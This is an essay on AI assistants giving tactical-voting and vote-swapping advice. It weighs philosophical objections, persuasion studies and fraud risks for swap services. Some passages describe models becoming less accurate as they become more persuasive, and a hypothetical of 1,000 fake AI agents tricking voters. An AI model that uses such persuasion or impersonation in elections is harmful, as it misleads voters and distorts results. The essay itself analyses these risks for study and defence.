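Some measures of neutrality that suit political debates don't suit tactical questions. Anthropic counts it as an improvement that Claude Opus 4.8 acknowledges opposing perspectives more often than Opus 4.7 did. But a voter who asks how to stop candidate A from winning hasn't asked for the case for A, and an assistant that supplies it is second-guessing her aim. An assistant that does this only to people who want to stop left-wing candidates is also biased.

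The test should include supporters of small parties on both sides, such as Greens and Libertarians, to check whether the assistant is quicker to tell one group that their candidate can't win. It should also ask for messages to possible swap partners on behalf of each party, because GPT-6 Luna's answers about the neighbour's email were uneven.

A test comparing an assistant's accuracy for left and right would need far more than 36 pairs of questions. If the assistant gets about 80% of answers right, 36 questions per side could reliably detect only gaps of about 18 percentage points or more. With 400 per side, the test could detect a gap of about six points.

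## Is vote swapping unfair to other voters?

In voting theory, a tactical vote that changes the result counts as "manipulation", even if it doesn't deceive or pressure anyone. A Nader supporter who told all his neighbours he was voting for Gore would still count as a manipulator if his vote changed the result in Florida.

Many theorists have nevertheless assumed that manipulation is bad. When critics pointed out how easily voters could manipulate the Borda count, its inventor, Jean-Charles de Borda, replied that he intended it only for honest men. *In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2008) argued that supporters of democracy have little reason to worry about manipulation.

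### Is a tactical vote insincere?

A Nader supporter who votes for Gore wants Gore to win, given that Nader can't. Dowding and van Hees call this sincere manipulation, because she votes for the outcome she is trying to bring about. They compare her to someone who buys beer because she can't afford champagne, without lying about which she prefers.

They call manipulation insincere if someone votes for one option to help a different one. Suppose a committee keeps the status quo, *x*, unless one option gets more first-place votes than any other. One member ranks *x* first, one ranks *y* first and two rank *z* first, so *z* wins. The supporter of *x* likes *z* least, so she puts *y* first instead. Then *y* and *z* tie with two votes each, and the committee keeps *x*, her real first choice.

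Dowding and van Hees proved that under some voting systems, voters never need this kind of trick. If a group of voters could gain by manipulating such a system, they could do it sincerely, by voting for the option they want to win. These are exactly the systems, including plurality, in which a winning option still wins if some voters move it to the top of their ballots. MacIntyre (2002), in *|n| cheers for democracy*, also rejected the charge of dishonesty in all but one of the cases he examined.

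The proof covers a single contest, but a swap involves two. The British swap between voters in Cheltenham and in Warwick and Leamington passes the sincerity test in both places, because each partner voted for a candidate they hoped would beat the Conservative. The American swap passes only in the swing state. A Harris supporter in California who votes for Jill Stein does so to get Harris a vote in Michigan, not to elect Stein.

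Her partner knows this, so she isn't deceiving him. But someone who reads the Californian results as a measure of support for the Greens will be misled. A one-for-one swap doesn't distort the national total, but each two-for-one swap gives the Greens one more vote than their actual support, which could help them qualify for federal funding. That is a reasonable objection to two-for-one swaps, though not to swapping in general.

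### Does tactical voting reward the better informed?

Mark Satterthwaite, who proved Gibbard's result independently, objected in his doctoral thesis that tactical voting favours voters who understand the system, wastes effort on finding out what other people want, and gives everyone a reason to hide their own preferences. He also argued that it makes politicians' voting records harder to interpret and results harder to predict.

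Dowding and van Hees accept that well-informed voters gain an advantage, but they blame unequal information rather than tactical voting. They also think the effort is worthwhile, because tactical voters have to learn how the voting system works and what their fellow citizens think. People can hide their preferences even when there are only two candidates and nothing to gain from a tactical vote. For example, Bush supporters could pretend to back Gore so that real Gore supporters feel safe staying at home.

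Dowding and van Hees's answer that voters have a reason to learn is only partly convincing. That reason doesn't much help someone with two jobs and no time to read polls, and they concede that the resulting inequality could sometimes be very great. Swapping also demands more than ordinary tactical voting, because a swapper has to know that swaps exist, find a partner and judge a race in a place she may never have visited. But publishing clear information would reduce this inequality, and discouraging swaps would still leave well-informed people free to vote tactically by themselves.

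A related complaint is that Nader's supporters had two candidates to choose from, their favourite and their fallback, while supporters of Bush and Gore had only one. Dowding and van Hees reply that democratic equality requires only that each person has one vote, whether or not it goes to their favourite. A Nader supporter who votes for Gore has used her one vote. A swapper has too, although she also affects how somebody else votes, as does anyone who persuades a friend to vote differently.

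### Who bears the cost of voting for the lesser evil?

Some philosophers think tactical voting involves a moral sacrifice by the voter. *Still unsure who to vote for?* (Poama, 2025) summarises a theory Poama developed with Elise Roumeas. They treat a strategic vote as a compromise with oneself, in which the voter gives up something that matters to her morally or politically. A Dutch voter who picks the larger of two similar left-wing parties because it is ahead in the polls doesn't make such a compromise, because she gives up almost nothing.

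Poama suggests that if the thought of voting for the stronger party causes you no regret, sadness or shame, you probably aren't a strategic voter. He quotes a Mexican voter who in 2022 called his strategic vote "a VERY sad vote". This definition is narrower than the usual one, and it seems odd that two people could cast the same ballot for the same reason and only the one who feels bad about it would count as a strategic voter. But many people do feel bad about voting this way, and counting votes doesn't reveal it.

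Lesser-evil voting also burdens some people more than others. *Voters' moral burdens, political equality, and resistance to far-right populism* (Mraz, 2025) argues that it is unfair if this moral burden falls mainly on those who have already borne or fought the most injustice. Mraz still thinks they should vote for the lesser evil if that is necessary to defend democracy, but argues that they are sometimes entitled to abstain or cast a protest vote.

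One argument for vote swapping is that it shares the burden of voting tactically. A Michigan voter who is appalled by the war in Gaza but votes for Harris without swapping bears that burden alone. If she swaps, a Harris supporter in California takes on part of it by casting the Michigan voter's protest vote instead of voting for Harris.

### Volacu's defence of barter

In *Electoral Quid pro Quo* (2019), the political theorist Alexandru Volacu defended vote barter, in which people trade a vote on one issue or election for a vote on another. He thinks the philosophical case for letting people sell votes fails, but that the objections to vote selling don't rule out barter.

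He argues for allowing barter because it could help disadvantaged groups reduce the injustice they face and could reduce voting from ignorance. For example, a tenant who knows nothing about the candidates for county judge could vote for the lawyer's choice in exchange for the lawyer's vote on rent control. The tenant gets more say on the issue that affects her most, and someone informed decides how her vote for judge is cast.

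Neither reason applies very well to these swaps. Swappers usually know and care about the election on both sides of the trade, so they aren't giving up an ignorant vote. Their bargaining power depends on where they live rather than on how badly off they are. Opponents of the Gaza war in Michigan could trade one vote for two protest votes, but those in California had no swing-state vote to offer. Volacu's reasons therefore support swapping only modestly, and the defence of swapping depends more on whether the objections to selling votes also apply to it.

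### Equality and wealth

In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), the philosopher Debra Satz objects to vote markets because they would give the rich too much power. Poor people need money more, so they would be far more likely to sell.

Christopher Freiman defended vote sales in *Vote Markets* (2014). He argued that both the buyer and the seller expect to gain, and that the state already lets people vote as selfishly or foolishly as they like. A market could also reflect how strongly people feel. If 51% of voters slightly prefer A and 49% strongly prefer B, B's supporters could buy enough votes to win, which may be the better result. Politicians already win support by promising subsidies to particular groups, so he saw little reason to forbid them to offer the same people cash.

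Freiman replies to Satz that the state could limit how many votes anyone buys, just as it limits campaign spending. *Against Vote Markets* (Archer and Wilson, 2014) rejects that answer, and regulation does seem to face a dilemma. A loose limit lets the rich gain power over the poor, but a strict one also stops the 49% from buying the votes they need, and their ability to do so was one of the main attractions of the market. *Impartiality and democracy* (Jeffers, 2022) points out that a high bid doesn't show that the bidder cares more, because a billionaire can outbid thousands of poorer people on a question that matters just as much to them.

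Satz has the better argument about selling votes, but it barely applies to swapping them. Jeffers makes the general point when he discusses voting systems that give everyone an equal budget of credits to spread across issues. People who use these systems, like people who swap votes, exchange influence for influence, so the rich can't turn their money into votes.

The philosopher Bowen compared vote swapping with vote buying on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog. A reader replied that a swap is reciprocal and buying a vote isn't, but reciprocity can't be the whole difference, because a vote seller also gets something in return. The reader also imagined two voters who buy each other beer to change each other's votes. Their deal is reciprocal, but it has the same fault as a sale, since each votes for the sake of a drink.

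### Is a vote yours to trade?

Another objection is that votes belong to the whole community, so individuals have no right to transfer them. *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attributes this view to some critics of vote buying. Jeffers compares voters to jurors, who have a right to vote on a defendant's guilt but no right to sell that vote.

The comparison between voters and jurors is a problem for vote swapping as well as vote selling. Suppose two jurors in different trials agree that one will convict if the other acquits. This is outrageous even though no money changes hands. Freiman replies to this kind of objection that if we banned vote sales because votes should serve the common good, we would also have to ban uninformed people from voting. That reply doesn't help here, because courts hold jurors to standards that nobody applies to voters.

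A better reply is that the jurors are deciding two unrelated questions, and each defendant deserves a verdict on the evidence in his own case. The voters in Cheltenham and Warwick, by contrast, were both helping to decide who would govern Britain. Each could honestly say that the two votes together best served the common good as they saw it. The tenant and the lawyer would find that harder to say, since a vote on rents has nothing to do with who would make a good judge. The objection is therefore more serious for Volacu's wider form of barter than for swaps within one national election.

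In *Vote markets, democracy and relational egalitarianism*, the objection to vote sales is that buyers and sellers typically fail to relate to each other as equals. Two strangers who swap votes are on fairly equal terms, since each has one vote, wants something from the other and can walk away.

Vote swapping may be a problem if one swapper has power over the other. Jeffers cites an argument by Nicolas Maloberti that a market in votes weakens the secret ballot, because people reveal their preferences by how they respond to offers. Swaps could have the same effect. An employee whose manager proposes a swap has to reveal her politics or invent an excuse, and may worry about doing either. A swap between strangers avoids this problem.

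### Influence where you don't live

People in Cheltenham might object that their MP should answer to Cheltenham, and that a voter in Warwick shouldn't influence who gets elected there. But only residents vote in Cheltenham, and the swapper there chose to take part and could change her mind in the polling booth. Outsiders also donate, knock on doors and write newspaper articles to influence the result, and few people think that's unfair.

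But a canvasser gives residents reasons to prefer a candidate, while a swap partner offers them a vote in another constituency. A resident might vote against a hard-working local MP because of a deal that has nothing to do with the MP's record. Whether this is unfair depends on how much the swap partner has at stake. According to one theory of democracy in the encyclopedia, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Taken literally, this would give most of the world a vote for the American president. But it helps explain why a voter in Warwick has a legitimate interest in who represents Cheltenham, since Cheltenham's MP votes on laws that apply in both places.

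That defence is much weaker for local offices. If a voter in Leeds swapped her mayoral vote with a voter in Bristol, each would influence the government of a city whose decisions hardly affect them. The other residents of both cities would have good reason to complain.

### Trades that leave everyone worse off

A trade that benefits both partners can harm everyone else. Economists call such side effects externalities. The encyclopedia repeats Freiman's point that externalities alone can't condemn vote buying, because persuading someone to change their vote has them too. But William Riker and Steven Brams showed in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973) that they can add up in a surprising way.

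*Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) reproduces their example. Three legislators decide each of six bills by majority vote. Each number is what a legislator gains or loses if a bill passes. A bill that fails is worth zero to everyone.

| Legislator | X | Y | W | Z | T | V | Total if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
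| 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

Two of the three support each bill, so without trades all six pass and everyone gets 2. But legislator 2 hates Y and only mildly likes X, while legislator 3 hates X and only mildly likes Y. If 2 agrees to vote against X and 3 agrees to vote against Y, both bills fail. Each of them avoids a loss of 4 and gives up a gain of 2. Legislator 1, who wanted both bills, loses 6. Each of the other two pairs can then make a similar deal:

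| Stage | Legislator 1 | Legislator 2 | Legislator 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 trade, so X and Y fail | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 trade, so W and Z fail | −2 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 trade, so T and V fail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both partners gain 2 from every trade, and the legislator left out loses 6. After three trades, each legislator has gained twice and been left out once, so each one's total has fallen from 2 to 0. All three would have done better under a ban on trading, but no pair had a reason to stop.

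### When does trading votes help?

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had been more optimistic, arguing in 1962 that trading lets people give up influence on questions they hardly care about and gain it on those they care about a lot. They also thought trading would lead to the Condorcet winner, the combination of decisions that would beat every other in a majority vote. But R. E. Park's 1967 work implied that if such a combination exists and people judge each bill separately, they would get it by voting without any trades, so it can't be an advantage of trading.

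Casella and Macé reviewed the later research and concluded that trading votes, whether for other votes or for money, raises welfare only under restrictive assumptions. The problem is that a vote, unlike most goods, has a value that depends on who holds all the others. Once someone has a majority, further votes are worth nothing to them.

Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, modelled a group whose members can buy and sell votes before a yes-or-no decision. If anyone trades, one person ends up with enough votes to decide alone, and in large groups people do worse on the whole than under ordinary majority rule. Casella and Turban (2014), in *Democracy Undone*, studied the case where everyone knows which side has more supporters. Only the most passionate person on each side buys votes, and each tries to get a majority alone, so it no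 longer matters which side is larger.

This undermines Freiman's argument about the passionate 49%. A market does help minorities with strong feelings, but in laboratory experiments by Casella and other economists, the minority won too often when individuals traded votes in a market. When the leaders of the two sides traded on behalf of their groups, the minority won too rarely, but people still did better than without trading. Casella and Macé see more promise in letting each person save votes from one decision to use on another, which takes account of strong feelings without deals between voters.

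### How swaps differ from legislators' trades

Legislators in Riker and Brams's example give up results they want, as when legislator 2 helps to defeat bill X despite liking it. A typical vote swapper makes no such sacrifice. The partners in Cheltenham and Warwick both wanted the Conservative to lose in both places, so each vote they traded helped towards a result they both wanted. The American swap is similar, because the swing-state voter usually prefers Harris to Trump and the safe-state vote doesn't affect who wins. Swaps like these coordinate people who already share an opponent, and they can't produce the chain in which everyone ends up worse off.

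Vote swapping could in theory do damage if voters made a different kind of swap, in which supporters of three parties traded away seats they mildly wanted for seats they badly wanted, with different partners each time. Alliances do shift from place to place. In 2019 Labour supporters were swapping with Conservatives in Scotland and against them in England. But a voter has only a tiny chance of deciding an election, unlike legislators in a small committee, who can see which votes will decide a bill. A damaging chain of swaps would need thousands of voters on each side to make the same trades and keep their word, even though they can't check each other's ballots.

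Swaps can still leave other voters worse off. If swaps defeat the Conservative in Cheltenham, Conservative voters there lose out. But they would lose just as much if the same people had voted tactically without a deal, and losing to a candidate whom most voters prefer isn't an injustice.

Other voters have a stronger complaint if only one side swaps. For example, a state might have a large and a small party on both the left and the right, with supporters of each small party preferring their own side's large party to the other side's.

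| Votes | Large right | Large left | Small right | Small left | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swaps | 46% | 45% | 5% | 4% | Right |
| Half the small left party's supporters swap | 46% | 47% | 5% | 2% | Left |
| All small-party supporters vote tactically | 51% | 49% | 0% | 0% | Right |

Suppose voters prefer the right-wing candidate to the left-wing one by 51% to 49%, but the left-wing candidate wins because only left-wing voters swapped. A right-wing voter could fairly say that the result reflects which side was better organised, although organisation also decides plenty of elections without swaps. The unfairness would disappear if supporters of a small right-wing party voted tactically or swapped too, so it matters whether they know about swapping and can use the same services.

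## What changes when one AI system coordinates many voters?

Websites coordinated voters long before chatbots could. In 2000, vote-swapping sites used software to pair strangers, and in 2019 Best for Britain recommended a candidate in almost every seat. In Russia that year, voters could get Smart Voting's recommendations from a bot on the messaging app Telegram.

A central recommender can move many votes without AI. Turchenko, in *How smart is Smart Voting?*, studied the 2019 municipal elections in St Petersburg, where candidates could stand in several constituencies. Smart Voting endorsed 94 candidates in some of their constituencies but not in others, so he could compare each candidate's results with and without the endorsement. After allowing for party and local competition, he found that the endorsement added 7% of the vote. *Coordinated Voting Against the Autocracy* (Turchenko and Golosov,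 2023) found that Smart Voting also helped candidates across the country in 2020.

People who visited StopTheTories.Vote knew what its organisers wanted, but supporters of every party use ChatGPT. Tactical voting websites published their recommendations, so a journalist could check every seat, whereas a chatbot answers in private and may tell two neighbours different things. It can also argue with a voter who hesitates, and AI agents can write to thousands of possible swap partners.

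### Advice that makes itself true

Suppose a poll puts A on 41%, B on 30% and C on 29%, and all supporters of B and C prefer either of them to A. But the poll is wrong, and real support is 27% for B and 32% for C. Relying on the poll, an assistant tells people who want to stop A to vote for B, so 5% of the electorate switches from C to B.

| What happens | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
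| Poll | 41% | 30% | 29% | A |
| Real support | 41% | 27% | 32% | A |
| The assistant moves 5% from C to B | 41% | 32% | 27% | A |
| Another 10% then follow from C to B | 41% | 42% | 17% | B |
| No assistant, and local campaigners move 10% from B to C | 41% | 17% | 42% | C |
| The campaigners and the assistant both move voters | 41% | 22% | 37% | A |

The advice was wrong when the assistant gave it, because C was five points ahead of B. Once people have followed it, B is five points ahead of C. The next poll will probably show B in second place, and the advice will look right. If another 10% then switch, B wins. That suits voters who only wanted to stop A, but C's supporters could fairly complain that a polling error and a chatbot's advice determined which challenger won.

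Both groups do worse in the last row. Local campaigners had persuaded enough people to vote for C, but A won the seat because of the assistant's bad advice.

A random sample of 1,000 people would be unlikely to get the gap between B and C wrong by six points. But even a perfectly conducted poll of that size would leave about a one-in-three chance that C was really ahead. Real polls can miss by much more, as the last one before the Gorton and Denton by-election did.

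Parties already compete to look like the only viable challenger. Full Fact's *The Gorton and Denton by-election* (2026) describes a Labour advert whose figures came from 62 respondents. The Greens claimed that "only the Greens can stop Reform", citing a model that at the time projected a Labour win with the Greens third. The political scientist Rob Ford told Full Fact that no reliable data could settle which party was the main challenger. If most voters had asked the same assistant and it had named one party, its answer could have made that party the main challenger, even without better evidence.

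If voters consult different sources, their mistakes partly cancel out. But voters who want to stop A need to agree on an alternative, because A can win if they split. Even a recommendation based on a coin toss would stop A if enough people followed it. The greatest danger comes from bad advice with enough followers to disrupt other efforts but too few to elect anyone.

A widely used model can also repeat the same mistake in hundreds of districts. Atkinson and Saproza warned that biases like Gemini's towards the AfD are extremely difficult to trace. Traditional voting aids usually publish how they match voters to parties, which makes their biases easier to trace. But *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research that found seemingly small design choices substantially changed the recommendations of Smartvote, a Swiss voting aid.

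Moving 5% of an electorate would be a lot for a chatbot today. Few Americans wanted a chatbot's suggestions on how to vote in the 2026 midterms, and most of those who did probably didn't ask about tactical voting. But Best for Britain's recommendations had almost that large an effect in 2019, so an assistant could plausibly do the same if many more people asked it for tactical voting advice.

The assistant could avoid choosing between B and C by telling voters that the race for second place is too close to call. That would be honest, but if everyone then voted for their favourite, A would win.

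### Why complexity is a weak barrier

Gibbard's theorem shows that voters can sometimes gain by voting tactically, but they still have to work out how. In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested that this difficulty might protect elections. They described a voting system in which counting the votes is easy but finding a successful tactical ballot is NP-hard, even for someone who knows how everyone else voted. Nobody knows a method that solves every large case of an NP-hard problem quickly. Bartholdi and Orlin later proved a similar result for the single transferable vote, a system in which voters rank the candidates and votes transfer when a candidate is eliminated.

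*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) gave one reason to rely on this barrier: software agents trying to influence an election would lack both human intuition and the computing power to solve NP-hard problems. AI agents now have something much closer to human intuition, but the barrier was already weak for other reasons.

NP-hardness only means that some cases are hard, so an ordinary election may still be easy to manipulate. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) cites research suggesting that many voting systems are relatively easy to manipulate in typical cases. *Detecting Possible Manipulators in Elections* (2014) cites experiments in which Toby Walsh found the single transferable vote easy to manipulate in practice.

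The barrier also disappears when there are few candidates. There are only 120 ways to rank five candidates, so a computer can try them all. Under plurality, a voter has only five possible votes to compare.

A voter's bigger problem is not knowing how other people will vote. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote tactically with limited information. The networks learned to manipulate the Borda count fairly easily but struggled with instant-runoff voting (the single transferable vote with one winner). Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a similar test for language models, using 600 small elections, but published no results for any model.

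An AI assistant helps a tactical voter mainly by finding polls, explaining them and contacting other voters. All of this was possible before, but it took time.

### How persuasive are chatbots?

An assistant could also change which candidate a voter wants to stop. Studies published in Nature and Science in December 2025 tested how well chatbots can change political views.

For the Nature study, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about two to three points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The chatbots had more effect on people who initially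 opposed their candidate. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025).

Those points measure support rather than votes. Lin, in *Governing AI Persuasion*, reports that in a similar experiment in Canada, one in 11 people who talked to a chatbot supporting Mark Carney switched their stated vote to him, and one in 13 who talked to a chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre switched to him. The researchers also ran an experiment in Poland, and in all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

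The much larger *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. On average, a conversation moved people's opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

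Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than one point. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, which suggests a chatbot could have more influence than a campaign website with the same arguments.

Models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. About 30% of the claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions, compared with 16% on average. Models made more mistakes when they produced more claims. The false claims didn't seem to be what persuaded people, because telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive.

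*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The models changed people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers limited a model to human message length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. Most of AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide quickly.

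### Does persuasion work in everyday use?

People rarely have these conversations outside experiments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some, the chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end of the eight weeks.

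Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Hidden persuasion changed support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about one percentage point, which could easily have been chance, while the conversation changed it by about 21 points. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never came across the subject. People in that group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

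The result is reassuring about secret campaigns hidden in recipes and travel plans, but less so about tactical voting. A voter who asks how to stop a candidate has already started a political conversation, in which an assistant could use the same methods as the chatbots in the shorter experiments.

Ordinary advice may have much less effect than deliberate persuasion. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody, and neither kind of advice changed what they did. But deciding how generous to be is different from deciding how to vote tactically, where a single fact, such as which candidate is second, may change a voter's choice.

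### How advice becomes advocacy

An adviser takes the voter's aim as given, whereas an advocate tries to change it or to win support for a particular candidate. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that B and C swap places in the polls. An adviser who had recommended B to help a voter stop A would now recommend C, while an advocate for B would look for another reason to vote for B.

Advice can turn into advocacy during a conversation. Suppose the assistant recommends voting for B to stop A, and the voter, who prefers C, hesitates. The assistant could explain again how close the race is and let her decide. If it instead lists everything wrong with A, it is trying to make her care more about stopping A. That is advocacy even if every criticism is true, because she didn't ask for help deciding how much to dislike A.

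Training could teach a vote-swapping chatbot to pressure people who would rather vote for their favourite, even if nobody intended it. In the Science study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies. This made the open models they tested 2.3 points more persuasive and slightly less accurate. A vote-swapping service that trained its chatbot to maximise completed swaps would be doing something similar.

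### Fake partners and stolen identities

A service that matches voters also has to protect them from one another and from outsiders. The defences below help, but none protects voters completely.

| Risk | Defence | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A fake swap partner | Check that each user is a registered voter in the right district | A real voter can still lie about how they will vote |
| One person posing as many | Allow one account per registered voter | People can steal or borrow identities |
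| A leaked database of voting intentions | Collect little data and delete it soon after the election | An email address may be enough to identify someone |
| Pressure from an employer or family member | Provide no proof of the swap or the vote | Someone can still read messages on a shared or borrowed phone |
| Demands for photographed ballots | Ban such requests and block images | Partners can move to another app |
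| Biased recommendations or matches | Publish the method and let outsiders test it | The AI model may not follow the published method |

One person with many identities could do more damage than an ordinary cheat. Suppose a Harris supporter in California creates 1,000 AI agents that pose as different voters, and each promises a protest vote to someone in Michigan. If the Michigan voters respond as Coppock's participants did, Harris would gain about 320 votes. The Californian could cast at most one of the 1,000 promised protest votes.

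British swaps are more vulnerable to sabotage because both votes may count. A Conservative could pose as a Labour supporter from another constituency and ask a Liberal Democrat in Cheltenham to vote Labour there. The service could block this by refusing swaps that send votes to candidates with no chance of winning. But it would have to judge who has a chance, and could make the same mistake as the assistant that backed B.

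Checking phone numbers makes mass fraud more expensive, but one person can buy many numbers. Checking the electoral register is a stronger safeguard, but it gives the service a list of voters' real names and voting intentions. To avoid that, a separate organisation could verify each voter and issue an anonymous single-use code. The matching service would see only the code, the district and the proposed swap. People could still sell their codes, and swap partners who talked to each other might reveal who they were.

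### What happened to Smart Voting's users

Even a small amount of data can be dangerous, as a leak in Russia shows. In April 2021, hackers released email addresses that Alexei Navalny's team had collected. Meduza reported that month that Leonid Volkov, one of the team's leaders, blamed a former employee who still had access to the mail server's logs, and said that no names or home addresses had leaked.

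The hackers then wrote to employers, naming staff who "support extremists". Three former employees of a state broadcaster told Meduza (2021) that six people had lost their jobs there. The Moscow Times (2021) reported that the Moscow metro had dismissed about 100 workers whose addresses were in the leak. Those addresses came from a sign-up list for protests, not from Smart Voting.

In August someone published the names and home addresses of thousands of people who had registered for Smart Voting. Volkov said the attackers had matched leaked email addresses to government databases. Meduza's *Knock, knock* (2021) describes police arriving at supporters' homes close to midnight the next day. A human rights group counted at least 170 people the authorities had contacted within 24 hours.

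A vote-swapping service may hold even more sensitive data, because it needs to know whom each person supports. If the matching happens inside a general AI assistant, the company may also store the conversation with the user's name and other personal details. Deleting the record of the match would not protect the user much if the conversation remained.

Pressure can also come from someone the voter knows. A manager could ask employees to show they had arranged swaps, or a husband could read his wife's messages. If the service provides no certificate and lets users cancel without telling anyone else, people under pressure can more easily pretend to comply. The secret ballot still protects their actual vote, but they may be too frightened to rely on it.

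An AI agent could demand photographed ballots from thousands of swappers, which would undermine the secret ballot and break the law in some places. A photograph is also weak evidence, because a voter can photograph one ballot and then ask for a replacement, or use AI to make a fake. A service that refuses all proof has to accept that some partners will cheat.

### The case for cheaper coordination

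In the example with A, B and C, 59% of voters prefer either challenger to A, yet A wins if they all vote for their favourite. Helping those voters coordinate would give most people a result they prefer. At present, people with time to follow polls and find tactical voting sites are best able to coordinate.

AI could make that help available to more people. Atkinson and Saproza argue that chatbots can reach people who don't use traditional voting aids, whose users tend to be young, educated and interested in politics. In their German test, Gemini's recommendations would have helped people with little formal education more than others. The test was about policy, but the same people may also benefit most from a clear explanation of a local race.

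Before modern chatbots existed, Navalny's team argued on a page of his website, *Smart Voting*, that the strategy could work only if voters united around one candidate in each district. In the 2019 Moscow city election, candidates endorsed by Smart Voting won 20 of the 45 seats. Turchenko thought the result would probably have been less impressive without Smart Voting, but that its exact contribution was hard to measure.

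Some writers propose a larger role for AI. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that would vote on legislation according to its owner's preferences. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) describes AI agents coordinating votes in online organisations that their members run collectively, but calls this "an exercise in imagination". Neither proposal is about tactical voting in public elections, and both would give AI agents votes to cast, whereas an assistant that only helps people coordinate leaves the final decision to each voter.

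Supporters of B and C could make a conditional pledge, telling a service that they would switch to the stronger challenger if enough others did the same. The service would count supporters of each, announce which challenger had more, and ask people to switch only if the pledges were enough to beat A. Voters would then have a reason to switch that didn't depend on one uncertain poll. Most would also have little reason to break the pledge, since they all want A to lose.

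The people who sign up might not represent all the supporters of B and C, so the service could still choose the weaker challenger. Supporters of A could also make fake pledges to split the vote against A. To prevent that, the service would need identity checks, and it would have to protect a list of people who wanted A to lose.

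## Which requests should an assistant accept, and which should it refuse?

People disagree about whether an assistant should help someone who asks it to build a pledge service like that. The three main positions are that an assistant should give no personal voting advice, that it should give information but no recommendation, and that it should help with any lawful aim, as a knowledgeable friend would.

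### No personal voting advice

Writing for the campaign group Liberties, Simon argues that AI companies should tell people how to vote only if the advice is highly accurate and consistent, and the companies explain how they produce it and take responsibility for its mistakes. Simon also argues that chatbots should send people who ask about elections to official election sites or trusted voting advice tools. Brazil's electoral court went further and barred chatbots from telling people how to vote, even if the advice is good. Its president, Cármen Lúcia, had warned in January 2026 that chatbots could lead to the "contamination" of the October vote, AFP reported.

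The best argument for this position is that voters can't tell good advice from bad. Established voting aids usually publish their method and give the same answer to the same inputs, and the chatbots in Hungary did neither. Liberties suspects that the chatbots' opening disclaimers made this harder by making the advice sound careful.

But a referral may not answer a tactical question. An official election site doesn't show who is in second place, and most voting advice tools compare policies. Liberties criticised the chatbots for almost ignoring tactical voting, but a voter who switched to a policy-matching tool could have the same problem. Bans are also hard to enforce, as Brazil found.

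Simon could reply that she would allow advice once it is good enough. Tactical advice may reach her standards sooner than policy matching, because an assistant can cite a dated poll and explain how it used the poll, so anyone can repeat the steps. People can also check its claim about who was in second place against the election result, which they can't do with a claim about which party a voter should have liked.

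### Information without a recommendation

On the second view, an assistant should present the polls, explain the voting system and let the voter work out the rest. Rikki Powers of Baltimore used Claude in much this way. He asked it only for bullet points, checked some of the links and filled in his ballot himself. He told The New York Times, in the article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, that it took him an hour, compared with about 20 hours at the previous election.

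A voter who draws her own conclusion about which candidate to vote for may notice when the evidence is weak. The company also avoids recommending candidates to millions of people.

But an assistant can also steer people by choosing what to include. Yamil Velez told the newspaper that current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu quotes the political scientist Adam Berinsky, who warned voters to be wary of treating AI as a neutral source, although his team thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias. Even answers about procedure are risky, because American election rules differ by state, as States United points out.

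Withholding a recommendation can also make little practical difference. If A has 41%, B has 37% and C has 15%, anyone who wants to stop A can see that B has the best chance of doing so, and an assistant that gives the numbers but won't name B protects the company that makes it more than the voter.

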